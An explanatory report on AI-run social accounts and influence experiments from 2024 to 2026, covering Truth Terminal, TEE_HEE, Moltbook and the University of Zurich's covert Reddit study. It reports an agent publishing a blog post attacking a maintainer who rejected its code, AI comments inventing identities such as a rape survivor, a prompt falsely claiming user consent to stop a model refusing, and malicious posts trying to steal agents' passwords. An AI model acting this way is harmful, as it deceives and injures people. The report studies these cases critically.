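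A swarm would also have to adapt and build up followers over months, which most of these campaigns made little attempt to do. Anthropic has tested whether a model could run an influence campaign with little help. According to the summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, was better at this than earlier models but still needed a person to direct most of the steps. It could not effectively manage a network of personas or coordinate their posts by itself. This result applies to only one model, and newer ones may already be able to do these things.

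### The campaigns nobody caught

All of this evidence comes from campaigns that somebody discovered. Wanless noted in *On Disinformation* (2020) that knowledge of influence operations came largely from social media companies' data. AI companies' reports have since become a second source, but they include a campaign only if it used the company's models and the company noticed it and chose to publish it. According to OpenAI, the person linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that teams were also running open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and novel, so they are not a typical sample even of the campaigns it caught.

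Each company also sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic can see operators plan and write with Claude, but it can't see what happens to the content afterward. Meta can see the accounts that post it. In 2024 Meta reported 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts linked to STOIC, an Israeli company, according to Security Boulevard, but those counts measure the size of the network rather than the size of its audience.

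It is unclear whether the resulting bias makes success look rarer or more common than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns win a real audience, a true success rate of 20%, and investigators catch half of the 80 failures. If successful operators are also good at hiding and investigators catch only 10% of the successes, the reports will describe 40 failures and 2 successes, a success rate of about 5%. But popular campaigns also attract attention. If investigators catch 80% of the successes, the reports will describe 40 failures and 16 successes, or about 29%. Nimmo's remark that widely shared stories tend to attract journalists supports the second possibility, but it applies less to campaigns that try to stay small.

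Anthropic banned several campaigns before they could build an audience, so their low grades are weak evidence of how they would have done with another year. Stop News had more time, because its operators carried on after OpenAI first exposed it in October 2024, but its main X account still had only 172 followers by August 2025.

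## Well-known AI accounts and the people behind them, 2024–2026

Andy Ayrey's account Truth Terminal gained more than a thousand times as many followers on X as Stop News did, and in less time. Language models wrote the posts in both cases, so something else probably explains most of the difference. Truth Terminal is a good case for studying what that was, because Ayrey and the people around him did much of their work in public.

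### A joke religion and a coding error

In March 2024 Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, launched a website called Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talked to each other without stopping. They had about 9,000 conversations, according to Pirate Wires, which published *Slop World*. In one of them they invented a religion around "goatse", a notoriously obscene image from the early web. Ayrey picked out the conversations he liked and worked with another copy of Claude to write a mock-academic paper about the religion.

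He then fine-tuned a version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, which means he trained it further on a small collection of text. *Truth Terminal*, a LessWrong forum post reconstructing the events, reports that the collection consisted of about 500 of the strangest conversations plus the paper. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he had wanted a copy of himself, but that a mistake in his code had filled the training data with the remarks that had made Claude refuse to continue. The resulting model's output was crude, funny and attention-seeking.

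The model posted for almost three weeks before it first mentioned goatse. The LessWrong reconstruction therefore compares it to a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden behaviour that appears only when triggered. A simpler explanation is that Ayrey had trained it on a paper about goatse, so it was going to mention the subject eventually.

The account's first post, on 17 June 2024, was "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) reports that it had 40 likes after four months, by which time the account was famous. The model posted by writing a command in a simulated computer terminal, and its prompt included a reminder to return to Twitter if it got stuck on one train of thought.

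### Fifty thousand dollars

At first the account had a few dozen followers, according to Helm, a reporter for The Information. Then Ayrey posted a picture of the model's output about what it would do with $5 million. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, reposted it on 8 July with the words "FREE @truth_terminal" and began talking to the account in public.

Andreessen offered a grant, and the model replied with a list of costs: a processor of its own, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. The reply also included a suggested stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. Soon afterwards, the model gave its follower count as 8,500 in a conversation that Ettinger quotes in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become*.

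The model wrote its side of the negotiation, but Ayrey's picture had started it. Blockworks also guesses, in *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, that Ayrey nudged the model towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other people were trying to get its attention. But Andreessen had sought out the account himself, so the model would have needed little nudging to answer him.

### The token

The account spent the next three months joking and preaching about goatse. The events that made it famous took a little over three hours on the night of 10 October, according to the LessWrong reconstruction.

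- At 10:11 p.m. the account posted about an imaginary species called Goatseus Maximus.
- At 11:17 p.m. a cryptocurrency enthusiast replied with a link to a new token of nearly the same name, GOAT.
- At 1:16 a.m. Ayrey asked the account whether it endorsed the token.
- At 1:28 a.m. the account replied that it did.

Someone other than Ayrey created the memecoin GOAT. A memecoin is a token with no purpose except to let people bet on how popular a joke will become. Ayrey denied creating GOAT, and its creator was still unknown when Lazar wrote *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (2024). Lazar describes swarms of bots on X that look for popular jokes and promote tokens named after them, and these bots helped GOAT spread.

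Traders sent some of their tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet in the hope of a mention. Lazar puts its holding at about 1.93 million GOAT, so when the price first reached $0.52 the wallet was worth

1,930,000 × $0.52 ≈ $1.0 million,

and headlines announced the first AI millionaire. The model had made no trades. Strangers had given it the tokens, and Lazar points out that it could act on its money only through Ayrey. Ayrey himself reported holding 1.25 million GOAT, worth more than $800,000 at the time.

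The LessWrong reconstruction concludes that AI "can successfully manipulate markets". By then the account could certainly move prices. When it briefly endorsed another token on 21 October, that token's price rose by 30% within hours. But memecoin traders were betting on what other traders would do, so any account that enough of them were watching could have had the same effect.

People were watching this account largely because an AI was supposed to be writing it. GOAT's price plunged when somebody noticed a spelling mistake and took it as proof that a human was behind the posts, though the price later recovered. The drop suggests that the price depended partly on the belief that an AI was writing the jokes.

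### Where the followers came from

| Date | Followers | Recent events | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 2024 | A few dozen | About three weeks of posts | Helm |
| July 2024 | About 8,500 | Andreessen's grant | Ettinger |
| Mid-October 2024 | 63,400 | First week of GOAT | Ettinger |
| Later in October 2024 | 113,000 | GOAT worth about $450 million in total | Blockworks |
| March 2025 | About 250,000 | Thousands of imitation tokens | Pirate Wires |

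The first row comes closest to measuring how many followers the posts could attract without help from famous people. The account gained a few dozen followers in three weeks, which is about what the agents in Social Arena managed. A script that followed strangers on Twitter in 2011 would have gained more in a day. The large gains came around the time of Andreessen's attention and the token. A possible exception is the gain of 55,000 followers between July and mid-October, because we can't tell from the two counts how much of it came from three months of jokes and how much from one week of speculation.

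The model deserves some credit. Andreessen could have chosen any of the strange bots on X, and he chose this one because it made him laugh. Traders could also have named a token after a different joke that day. The posts were good enough to benefit from a lucky break, which most posts are not. But we can't tell from this one success how much better they were than the posts of the many similar experiments that no billionaire noticed.

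### What Ayrey approved

In *Truth Terminal*, the notes to their podcast episode, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) call the account an "autonomous chatbot" that generates its posts independently. Ayrey's own statements describe more human control. In July 2024 he wrote that "there's no unsupervised posting yet", according to Know Your Meme. Lazar reports that in October he said the model could post what it wanted, but that he filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. Blockworks reported that he approved the posts. He also had the account's passwords, though he said he never wrote posts himself and had deleted only two, both showing the goatse image. By 2025 he had added a filter that kept most cryptocurrency promoters away from the model, and he told Pirate Wires that there were things he didn't let it tweet.

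These statements differ somewhat, perhaps because his practice changed, but they agree that the model wrote the words and that Ayrey could stop them. He gave the most revealing description in his interview with Agnew, where he said he would "select branches". A language model can continue the same text in many ways. Ayrey looked through several continuations, picked an interesting one, and had the model carry on from there.

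Selection of this kind can matter a great deal. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 1% of a model's drafts are funny enough to spread widely. If the model posts every draft, one post in a hundred will be a hit. If a person with good taste reads 20 drafts and posts the best one, the chance that a post is a hit is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

In this example, the person writes nothing, but the account is 18 times as successful per post. The model's raw output and the published feed would give very different impressions of its ability. Nobody has published the drafts that Ayrey rejected, so the real figure for Truth Terminal cannot be calculated.

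This puts Truth Terminal at level two or three on the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, well below the full autonomy its fans imagined. Ayrey was fairly open about that, but outsiders had only his word for any of it, and he had a large financial interest in the account's reputation.

### TEE_HEE and the locked account

In late 2024 Nous Research, an AI company, and a team from the cryptocurrency firm Flashbots tried to remove the need to trust an AI account's operator. They launched TEE_HEE, an AI account on X that its builders could not log in to. They were reacting partly to Truth Terminal, and argued that nobody else could check whether Ayrey faithfully passed on everything the model wrote.

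The name comes from "trusted execution environment", or TEE, an area that the processor protects while a program runs. The computer's owner can switch the machine off but can't read or change what is inside that area. The builders handed over the account in four steps.

1. They gave the sealed program the password to an email account. The program checked that the email account had no recovery options, then changed the password to a new one that it generated itself.
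2. The program logged in to X and changed that password too. It linked the X account to the email address and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, so that nobody could get back in by another route.
3. The processor issued a signed certificate containing the name of the X account and a hash of the software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
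4. The program obtained permission to post through X's normal interface for software, and from then on it posted every 30 minutes.

The builders published their code, so a sceptic could read it, compute its fingerprint and compare that with the one in the certificate. If the two matched, the published code controlled the account, and it had no step in which a person approved or rejected a post.

This is much better evidence than a promise, and it rules out the kind of selection that Ayrey practised. It has some gaps, most of which Nous Research acknowledges. The language model ran outside the sealed program, which reached it through a commercial service called OpenRouter, so someone there could in principle have changed the replies. The arrangement also lasted only seven days, after which the program revealed the passwords to its builders in case something had gone wrong.

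Even without these gaps, the certificate would prove only that the program had sole control of the account. People still chose the model and wrote its instructions. A sealed program that posted random text would earn the same certificate. An agent with a certificate can still be a puppet if its instructions are detailed enough, so Nous Research overstates the certificate's value in its slogan that an agent without one is "just a sophisticated puppet". The certificate also doesn't show who spreads the posts. If TEE_HEE's followers came because its builders had announced an unusual experiment, the builders were partly responsible for the audience.

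Locking out the operator also makes it harder to block harmful posts. Ayrey used his access to keep racist posts off the internet. During the week that TEE_HEE's builders were locked out, they could have done that only by shutting the agent down.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, had the same problem with tens of thousands of accounts. It works like Reddit, with topic-based communities, comments and upvotes. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free harness. Each owner described their agent's personality in one file. Moltbook supplied another file with instructions for using the site and suggestions for what to post about.

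People could take part in what was supposed to be a conversation among machines by telling their agents what to post. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found that people could also post through an agent's account with an ordinary script, and it documented spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute. For a few days, a security hole let outsiders post as any agent. It also revealed that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each.

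Li looked for human involvement with a timing method that relies on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals. Moltbook's file told agents to wait at least four hours between visits. A person might prompt an agent at irregular times, such as three times in one evening and then not at all overnight.

Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. A low CoV means the posts are evenly spaced.

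Take an agent whose last six posts were 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours apart. The average gap is 20 / 5 = 4 hours. The gaps differ from that average by 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 hours. Squaring these differences gives 0, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, with an average of 0.02. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.02, about 0.14 hours, so

CoV = 0.14 / 4 ≈ 0.04.

Another agent has gaps of 0.5, 1, 0.5, 14 and 4 hours. The average is again 4 hours. The differences are 3.5, 3, 3.5, 10 and 0, and their squares are 12.25, 9, 12.25, 100 and 0, with an average of 26.7. The standard deviation is about 5.17 hours, so

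CoV = 5.17 / 4 ≈ 1.29.

Both agents post equally often, but the second one's rhythm looks like a person's. Its CoV also happens to equal the average on Moltbook.

Li's data covered 55,932 agents over 14 days, and Li calculated the CoV for every agent with at least five posts.

| CoV | Agents | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
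| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

This is where Li's main figures come from: 15.3% of active agents were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced. Only the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times counted as active, which excludes most of the site. Of all the agents in the data, Li classed 2.7% as autonomous and 9.6% as human-influenced, and the rest are unknown.

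### Can timing reveal a human?

The method assumes that an undisturbed agent posts at regular intervals, but OpenClaw agents decide at each heartbeat whether to post at all. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. Its gaps are then multiples of four hours, and a standard result for this kind of waiting time gives

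CoV = √(1 − p).

An agent that posts on half of its visits has a CoV of about 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group even though no human has intervened. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits to get below 0.5, so the 15.3% could be much too low.

Li's autonomous group could also include accounts that don't belong there. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts once each time makes six posts a day. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous made a median of 11.3, so many can't have been following the standard cycle. Some owners may have shortened the timer, but a spam script that posts every two hours would look the same. Li acknowledges that people could also imitate a heartbeat by prompting on a schedule.

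As a check, Li looked at what happened after the security hole forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours at the start of February. (Li gives the starting date as both 31 January and 1 February, but only the later one fits 44 hours.) The site had cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that people who were actively using their agents would reconnect them first. In the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

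The outage may have produced this result by itself. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours while the site was down would have an average gap of 124 / 21 ≈ 5.9 hours, a standard deviation of about 8.5 hours and a CoV of 1.44. It would count as human-influenced even though it posted perfectly regularly whenever the site was up. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, to exclude duplicate posts, but does not mention removing the outage. If the outage stayed in the data, any established agent that came back promptly would probably look irregular, with or without human influence.

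Li also draws opposite conclusions from the restart, writing in one place that human-operated agents returned first and in another that agents on a heartbeat resumed "before human operators re-engaged". Li uses the second claim to explain why the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart. The restart is a weak test of the method because either order of return would have supported it.

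The outage can't explain everything, because only 9.2% of active accounts looked autonomous in the peak days before the site came back, when their timing didn't yet contain the long gap. But Li also expected promotional language and the type of X account that owned the agent to go with human involvement, and both had almost no relation to the timing. Li takes this to mean that the three signs measure different kinds of human influence, but the timing could equally be measuring something else. Li admits that nobody had a list of agents known to be running alone to test the method against.

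### Who started the religion?

The same caution applies to the stories that made Moltbook famous. Li traced six of them to the first post containing certain keywords and judged that four originated with humans. Three of the four, including the lobster-themed religion "Crustafarianism", began with accounts that posted at irregular intervals. The fourth was hostility to humanity. The first account to post about it had a CoV of 0.88, in the unclear range, but such posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the outage to 0.06% afterwards. Li took this as a sign that people had been sustaining the theme. Of the other two stories, talk of "my human" came from Moltbook's own suggestions to agents, and claims about a secret language were ambiguous in origin.

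Li stresses that no story began with a clearly autonomous account. With so few stories this isn't surprising. Only four of the first authors had a usable timing score. If stories had started with active accounts at random, the chance that none of the four would be among the 15.3% classed as autonomous is

0.847⁴ ≈ 51%.

The fall in hostile posts is also ambiguous, since a joke can go out of fashion in a week. Li's conclusion that people were behind most of the viral stories may well be right, but the better evidence for it comes from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Li cites. Stewart found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

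Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, doubt that outsiders can settle such questions. For any post an agent writes by itself, a private instruction could have produced the same post at the same time, so a reader who sees only the post can't tell which happened, even with a better detector. As a partial exception, an agent that responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could have typed an instruction probably acted alone, but a slow response isn't evidence either way.

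Li argues that the right tools can solve the problem, but the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because timing can only give a rough idea of how many accounts in a large group have someone prompting them from day to day. It can't show who thought of a particular post or reveal instructions that an owner wrote before the agent's first heartbeat. For example, an agent told once to found a religion could then preach every four hours without further prompting.

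### An audience of agents

Popularity on Moltbook is weak evidence that an account could influence people, who have to be interested enough to stop scrolling. The account's audience there is other agents, which run on a timer and follow instructions in a file to check the site.

The agents' attention also seems to have been shallow. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks, according to Li. In 86% of cases, an agent first contacted another by commenting on a new post with fewer than ten upvotes, so agents were mostly responding to whatever was at the top of the feed. Posts that followed Moltbook's suggestions, such as sharing something the agent had helped its human with, averaged 38 upvotes and the rest averaged 8, so an agent could have become popular there just by following the suggestions.

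Votes and comments were also easy to fake. Four accounts, which Li believes one person probably controlled, wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on a single day. There were 88 agents per owner, so one person could give a post dozens of upvotes, even if one of their own agents had written it.

Influencing agents can still be useful to an attacker even if no human reads the posts, because many OpenClaw agents can install software and run commands on their owners' computers. *When Agents Talk* classed about 1.5% of Moltbook's posts as malicious, including attempts to steal passwords. But such attacks are closer to hacking than to winning an audience, and success at one is a poor predictor of success at the other.

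People did pay attention to Moltbook. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and a related token rose by 1,800%. But most of them saw it through screenshots that other people had chosen. Thousands of X users were picking from hundreds of thousands of posts, much as Ayrey had picked from one model's drafts, so the strangest posts reached the public whether or not they were typical.

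### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

An agent can affect someone's life with hardly any audience. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice against AI. Shambaugh wrote about the incident on his own blog, which probably brought the attack far more readers than the agent could have on its own.

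The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later, described the agent as a social experiment, and denied telling it to write the post or reading the post before publication. The operator also released the agent's personality file, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right.

If that account is true, the agent chose both the target and the words, though the operator still made an attack more likely by writing those instructions and leaving the agent to deal with strangers unsupervised. If the account is false and the operator privately ordered the attack, Shambaugh would have seen the same post. A complete log of the operator's messages to the agent could show which is true, as Ayrey's rejected drafts could help settle the similar question about Truth Terminal.

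## The Reddit experiment and the ethics of testing on live platforms, 2024–2026

Researchers who run their own AI accounts can keep the records that outsiders lack for Truth Terminal and MJ Rathbun. They can also compare versions of an AI in randomized tests, but they have to decide what to tell the people it interacts with. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran such a test on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum without telling users. The Atlantic's article on the test, *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), takes its title from a quote by Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades.

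### Three kinds of reply

The team counted how many of its replies earned a delta, ChangeMyView's award for changing a poster's mind. Its draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the software produced those replies.

1. A model threw out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three groups, or arms, balancing them by topic and readability.
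3. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament.
4. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, usually of around 15 minutes. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

In the generic arm, the models received only the post. In the personalised arm, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third arm used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

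The accounts followed a fixed procedure with a human check, so they were closer to very articulate socialbots than to agents. The team disclosed 34 of them, according to Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, but the draft's results cover only 478 posts.

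| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

### Invented survivors and counsellors

Many of the replies cited invented personal experiences. One account described being a male survivor of statutory rape, another argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to have worked at a domestic violence shelter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces all three comments.

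Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the experiment's comments, which the moderators later released with Reddit's permission. The AI claimed a personal, professional or demographic identity in 42.9% of them. A Llama model labelled the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed checked a sample of 100. The experiment's human reviewers approved these comments, so they either missed the false testimony or didn't regard it as harmful.

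In its prompt for guessing people's characteristics, the team also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns", probably to stop it from refusing. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt.

### What the numbers support

The comparison between the three AI arms is fair, because software assigned the posts at random. Personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones. If the 478 posts were split evenly, each arm had about 159, and the standard error of that difference is

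√(0.168 × 0.832 / 159 + 0.180 × 0.820 / 159) ≈ 0.043.

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 7 points in favour of generic replies to nearly 10 in favour of personalised ones. Hackenburg and colleagues had also found little benefit from personalisation, in a far larger sample. Personalisation was the most intrusive part of the experiment, yet there was little evidence that it helped. Fine-tuned replies did about 8 points worse than generic ones, which is harder to explain by chance, although the two arms also used different mixtures of models.

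The draft's main claim, that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans, is weakly supported because nobody assigned posts to human commenters at random. The AI's reply was the best of 16 candidates, while the human figure covers direct replies of every quality. The AI also answered quickly and skipped posts about recent events. According to the draft, adjusting for speed didn't change the result, but that adjustment doesn't account for the other differences.

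Deleted posts are another problem. The team replied to 1,061 posts and dropped the 583 that their authors or others later deleted. If people who delete their posts rarely award deltas, dropping them flatters the AI. Take the extreme case in which no deleted post produced a delta. The three arms averaged 14.6%, or about 70 deltas from 478 posts, so the success rate over all the posts would be

70 / 1,061 ≈ 6.6%.

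That is less than half the reported average but still more than twice the human figure. So the AI probably did outperform the typical human comment, but these data are not enough to determine by how much.

The team never compared honest replies with replies that invented a biography, so it is also unclear how much of the success came from argument and how much from false testimony. The released archive doesn't help much, since it doesn't record which experimental arm each comment belonged to. An arm without fake identities would have been more ethical and answered a more interesting question.

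The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, or roughly nine points for each post they answered. That is some evidence of standing in a community, although members gave the karma to invented personas.

### An approval that bound nobody

The draft describes the study as approved by the University of Zurich's ethics committee. But according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" when it reviewed the proposal in April 2024 as one of four studies, the only one with AI bots. It advised the researchers to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the team broke ChangeMyView's rule against undisclosed AI.

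The committee had also reviewed a different design from the one the researchers used. According to the forum's moderators in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the original plan used arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without going back to the committee.

The University of Zurich says the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards, so none of its researchers were involved while it ran. Its ethics commission still gave the principal investigator a formal warning. An ethics review is of little use if researchers can change a project's methods, move it outside the institution, and still cite the approval.

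The University of Zurich has closed only some of these gaps. The ethics committee's guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), still allows one application to cover several loosely planned studies for up to four years. Researchers need a new review only if a change to a study turns a "no" on a checklist into a "yes", and they judge this themselves. After the scandal, the university promised to coordinate with online communities before experiments, but the guide does not require this.

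### From a private message to legal demands

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended, and asked to tell the forum about it. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. The moderators asked them not to publish and complained to the university. The university replied that it couldn't block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the project had produced important insights at minimal risk.

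On 26 April the moderators announced the experiment to the forum themselves. They listed 13 accounts that were still active and said Reddit had already removed the others for breaking its terms. If there were 34 accounts in total, Reddit had removed about 21 before the announcement. This weakens the draft's suggestion that AI accounts could blend seamlessly into a community. The draft based that suggestion on the fact that no user had raised the possibility of AI, but Reddit had removed most of the accounts, whether or not it knew that AI was writing the comments.

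Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced formal legal demands and banned the remaining accounts. The researchers then apologised more fully, dropped the paper and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. They never published their names. One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

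### Facebook's altered feeds

Critics compared the experiment with one that Facebook ran for a week in 2012 and published in 2014. The company showed some users more positive posts from their friends and others more negative ones to see whether this changed what they wrote, and found a slight effect. The Facebook study involved more than 689,000 people, and its defenders argued that the company's data policy allowed it.

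Adam Kramer, one of the researchers, explained that Facebook had wanted to test the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. He also apologised, as Fortune (2014) reported. The question was reasonable, but users who accept a long policy when they open an account have not meaningfully agreed to a particular experiment.

Facebook changed which of their real friends' posts users saw. The Zurich team added false people to a conversation, which is a more serious deception even though it affected far fewer users. But Facebook controlled the whole feed and could compare randomly chosen groups of users, which gave it a cleaner comparison than the Zurich team's human baseline. A platform's cooperation can solve this statistical problem without solving the problem of consent.

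Scandals like these also affect other researchers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) notes that companies have cited fears of unethical research when restricting public-interest work, while continuing to experiment on their own users.

### When researchers may skip consent

Informed consent means that people agree to take part after learning what a study involves and what could go wrong. Ethics committees sometimes waive it. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst gives four conditions:

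- The study carries no more risk than everyday life.
- No other method can answer the question.
- The knowledge is worth the loss of consent.
- Researchers tell people as soon as possible afterwards, explain why, and let them withdraw their data.

Hurst adds that research in a community needs permission from whoever looks after it, just as a study in a school needs permission from the head teacher. Moderators look after ChangeMyView, and they have written that they would have refused permission.

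The Zurich study does badly on this list. Hurst thinks the fake trauma counsellor probably meant the study wasn't low-risk, although she admits that a committee might not have foreseen this. Later experiments have shown that other methods could have answered much of the question. The researchers planned to inform the forum, but a public announcement can't give each person a real chance to withdraw.

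Deception doesn't always rule out consent. For instance, researchers can tell volunteers that a study is about news in general and reveal afterwards that some of the news was false. Zurich's own guide requires researchers to give an explanation immediately after any deception and to get written permission to use data they collected covertly.

Correcting false claims afterwards can also undo some of the damage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for conspiracy theories and found that later corrections reversed the effect on belief. But the researchers knew exactly whom to correct, which would be difficult on a public forum because most people who read a false comment there leave no record of having seen it.

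### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. Anyone who publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception could matter for a test like Zurich's, in which a person checked the comments, but a direct reply to a stranger would probably still count as interaction. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but it isn't clear that a harness around a commercial model would qualify.

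A separate article bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban would be hard to apply to an argument about pit bulls, one of the topics the Zurich accounts commented on.

California's bot law, passed in 2018, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a sale or a vote. An account complies if it clearly discloses that it is a bot. Most ChangeMyView discussions involve neither sales nor votes, so the law would not have covered most of the Zurich comments. It also might not cover an agent that asks for donations, since a donation isn't obviously a sale.

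Private rules go further. ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI, and OpenAI's usage policies of January 2025 required users to tell people when they were interacting with an automated system. But enforcement is weaker. In 2026, Reddit asks an account to prove that a human runs it only when Reddit already suspects that none does, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). Researchers who follow the rules in their tests are therefore at a disadvantage against operators who ignore them.

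### Does a realistic test have to be secret?

The Zurich researchers argued that the AI had to be hidden because people who know they face an AI may react differently. For persuasion, the evidence is mostly against them. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 955 people discussed a dubious belief with GPT-4o. The conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI. Researchers can also get consent for a study without revealing who is speaking. In the 2026 experiments with expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues got everyone's consent but didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

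Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on people who had consented. They built a chatbot service, told volunteers that they might encounter persuasive information, and gave them four weeks to get used to the chatbot. Then they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

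The covert version had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question, that is about 1 percentage point compared with 21. Four in ten users of the covert version never saw the policy mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage conversations about the economy. This is the best evidence so far that an experiment with consenting participants can show how weak covert persuasion is in ordinary use. The usual survey experiment would have missed this weakness.

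Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, but 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. They paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment could not measure whether people would have chosen to use the chatbot unpaid, which is a serious gap in a test of audience-building. An AI label might not weaken an argument for people who are already reading it, but it could easily stop others from reading or following the account. It could also attract them, as Truth Terminal's supposed autonomy did. The case for hiding that an account is AI is therefore stronger in studies of attention than in studies of persuasion.

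The researchers also argued that tests should copy the conditions of malicious operators, who won't ask for consent. Such operators exist. Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Manufactured debate*, investigated at least 17.5 million comments on European broadcasters' social media accounts and found systematic manipulation, including political campaigns and automated hate speech. But this finding weakens the argument as much as it supports it, because if covert campaigns are already common, researchers can study those instead of starting another. They would lose random assignment, which matters for attribution, but the Zurich team also gave that up in its comparison with humans.

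### What the forum lost

The objection about consent applies even if nobody suffered. The best point in the researchers' defence is that posters on ChangeMyView ask strangers to argue with them. But the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI, and nobody asks for false testimony about rape. Anyone persuaded by such a story changed their mind because of something untrue.

Harm to trust is harder to assess. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still believe that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team added dozens of bots rather than only looking for existing ones, which weakens the argument that the experiment merely exposed trust that was already misplaced. Still, the critics gave no figures on whether people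 posted less afterwards, and the university gave none to support its claim that the risks were minimal.

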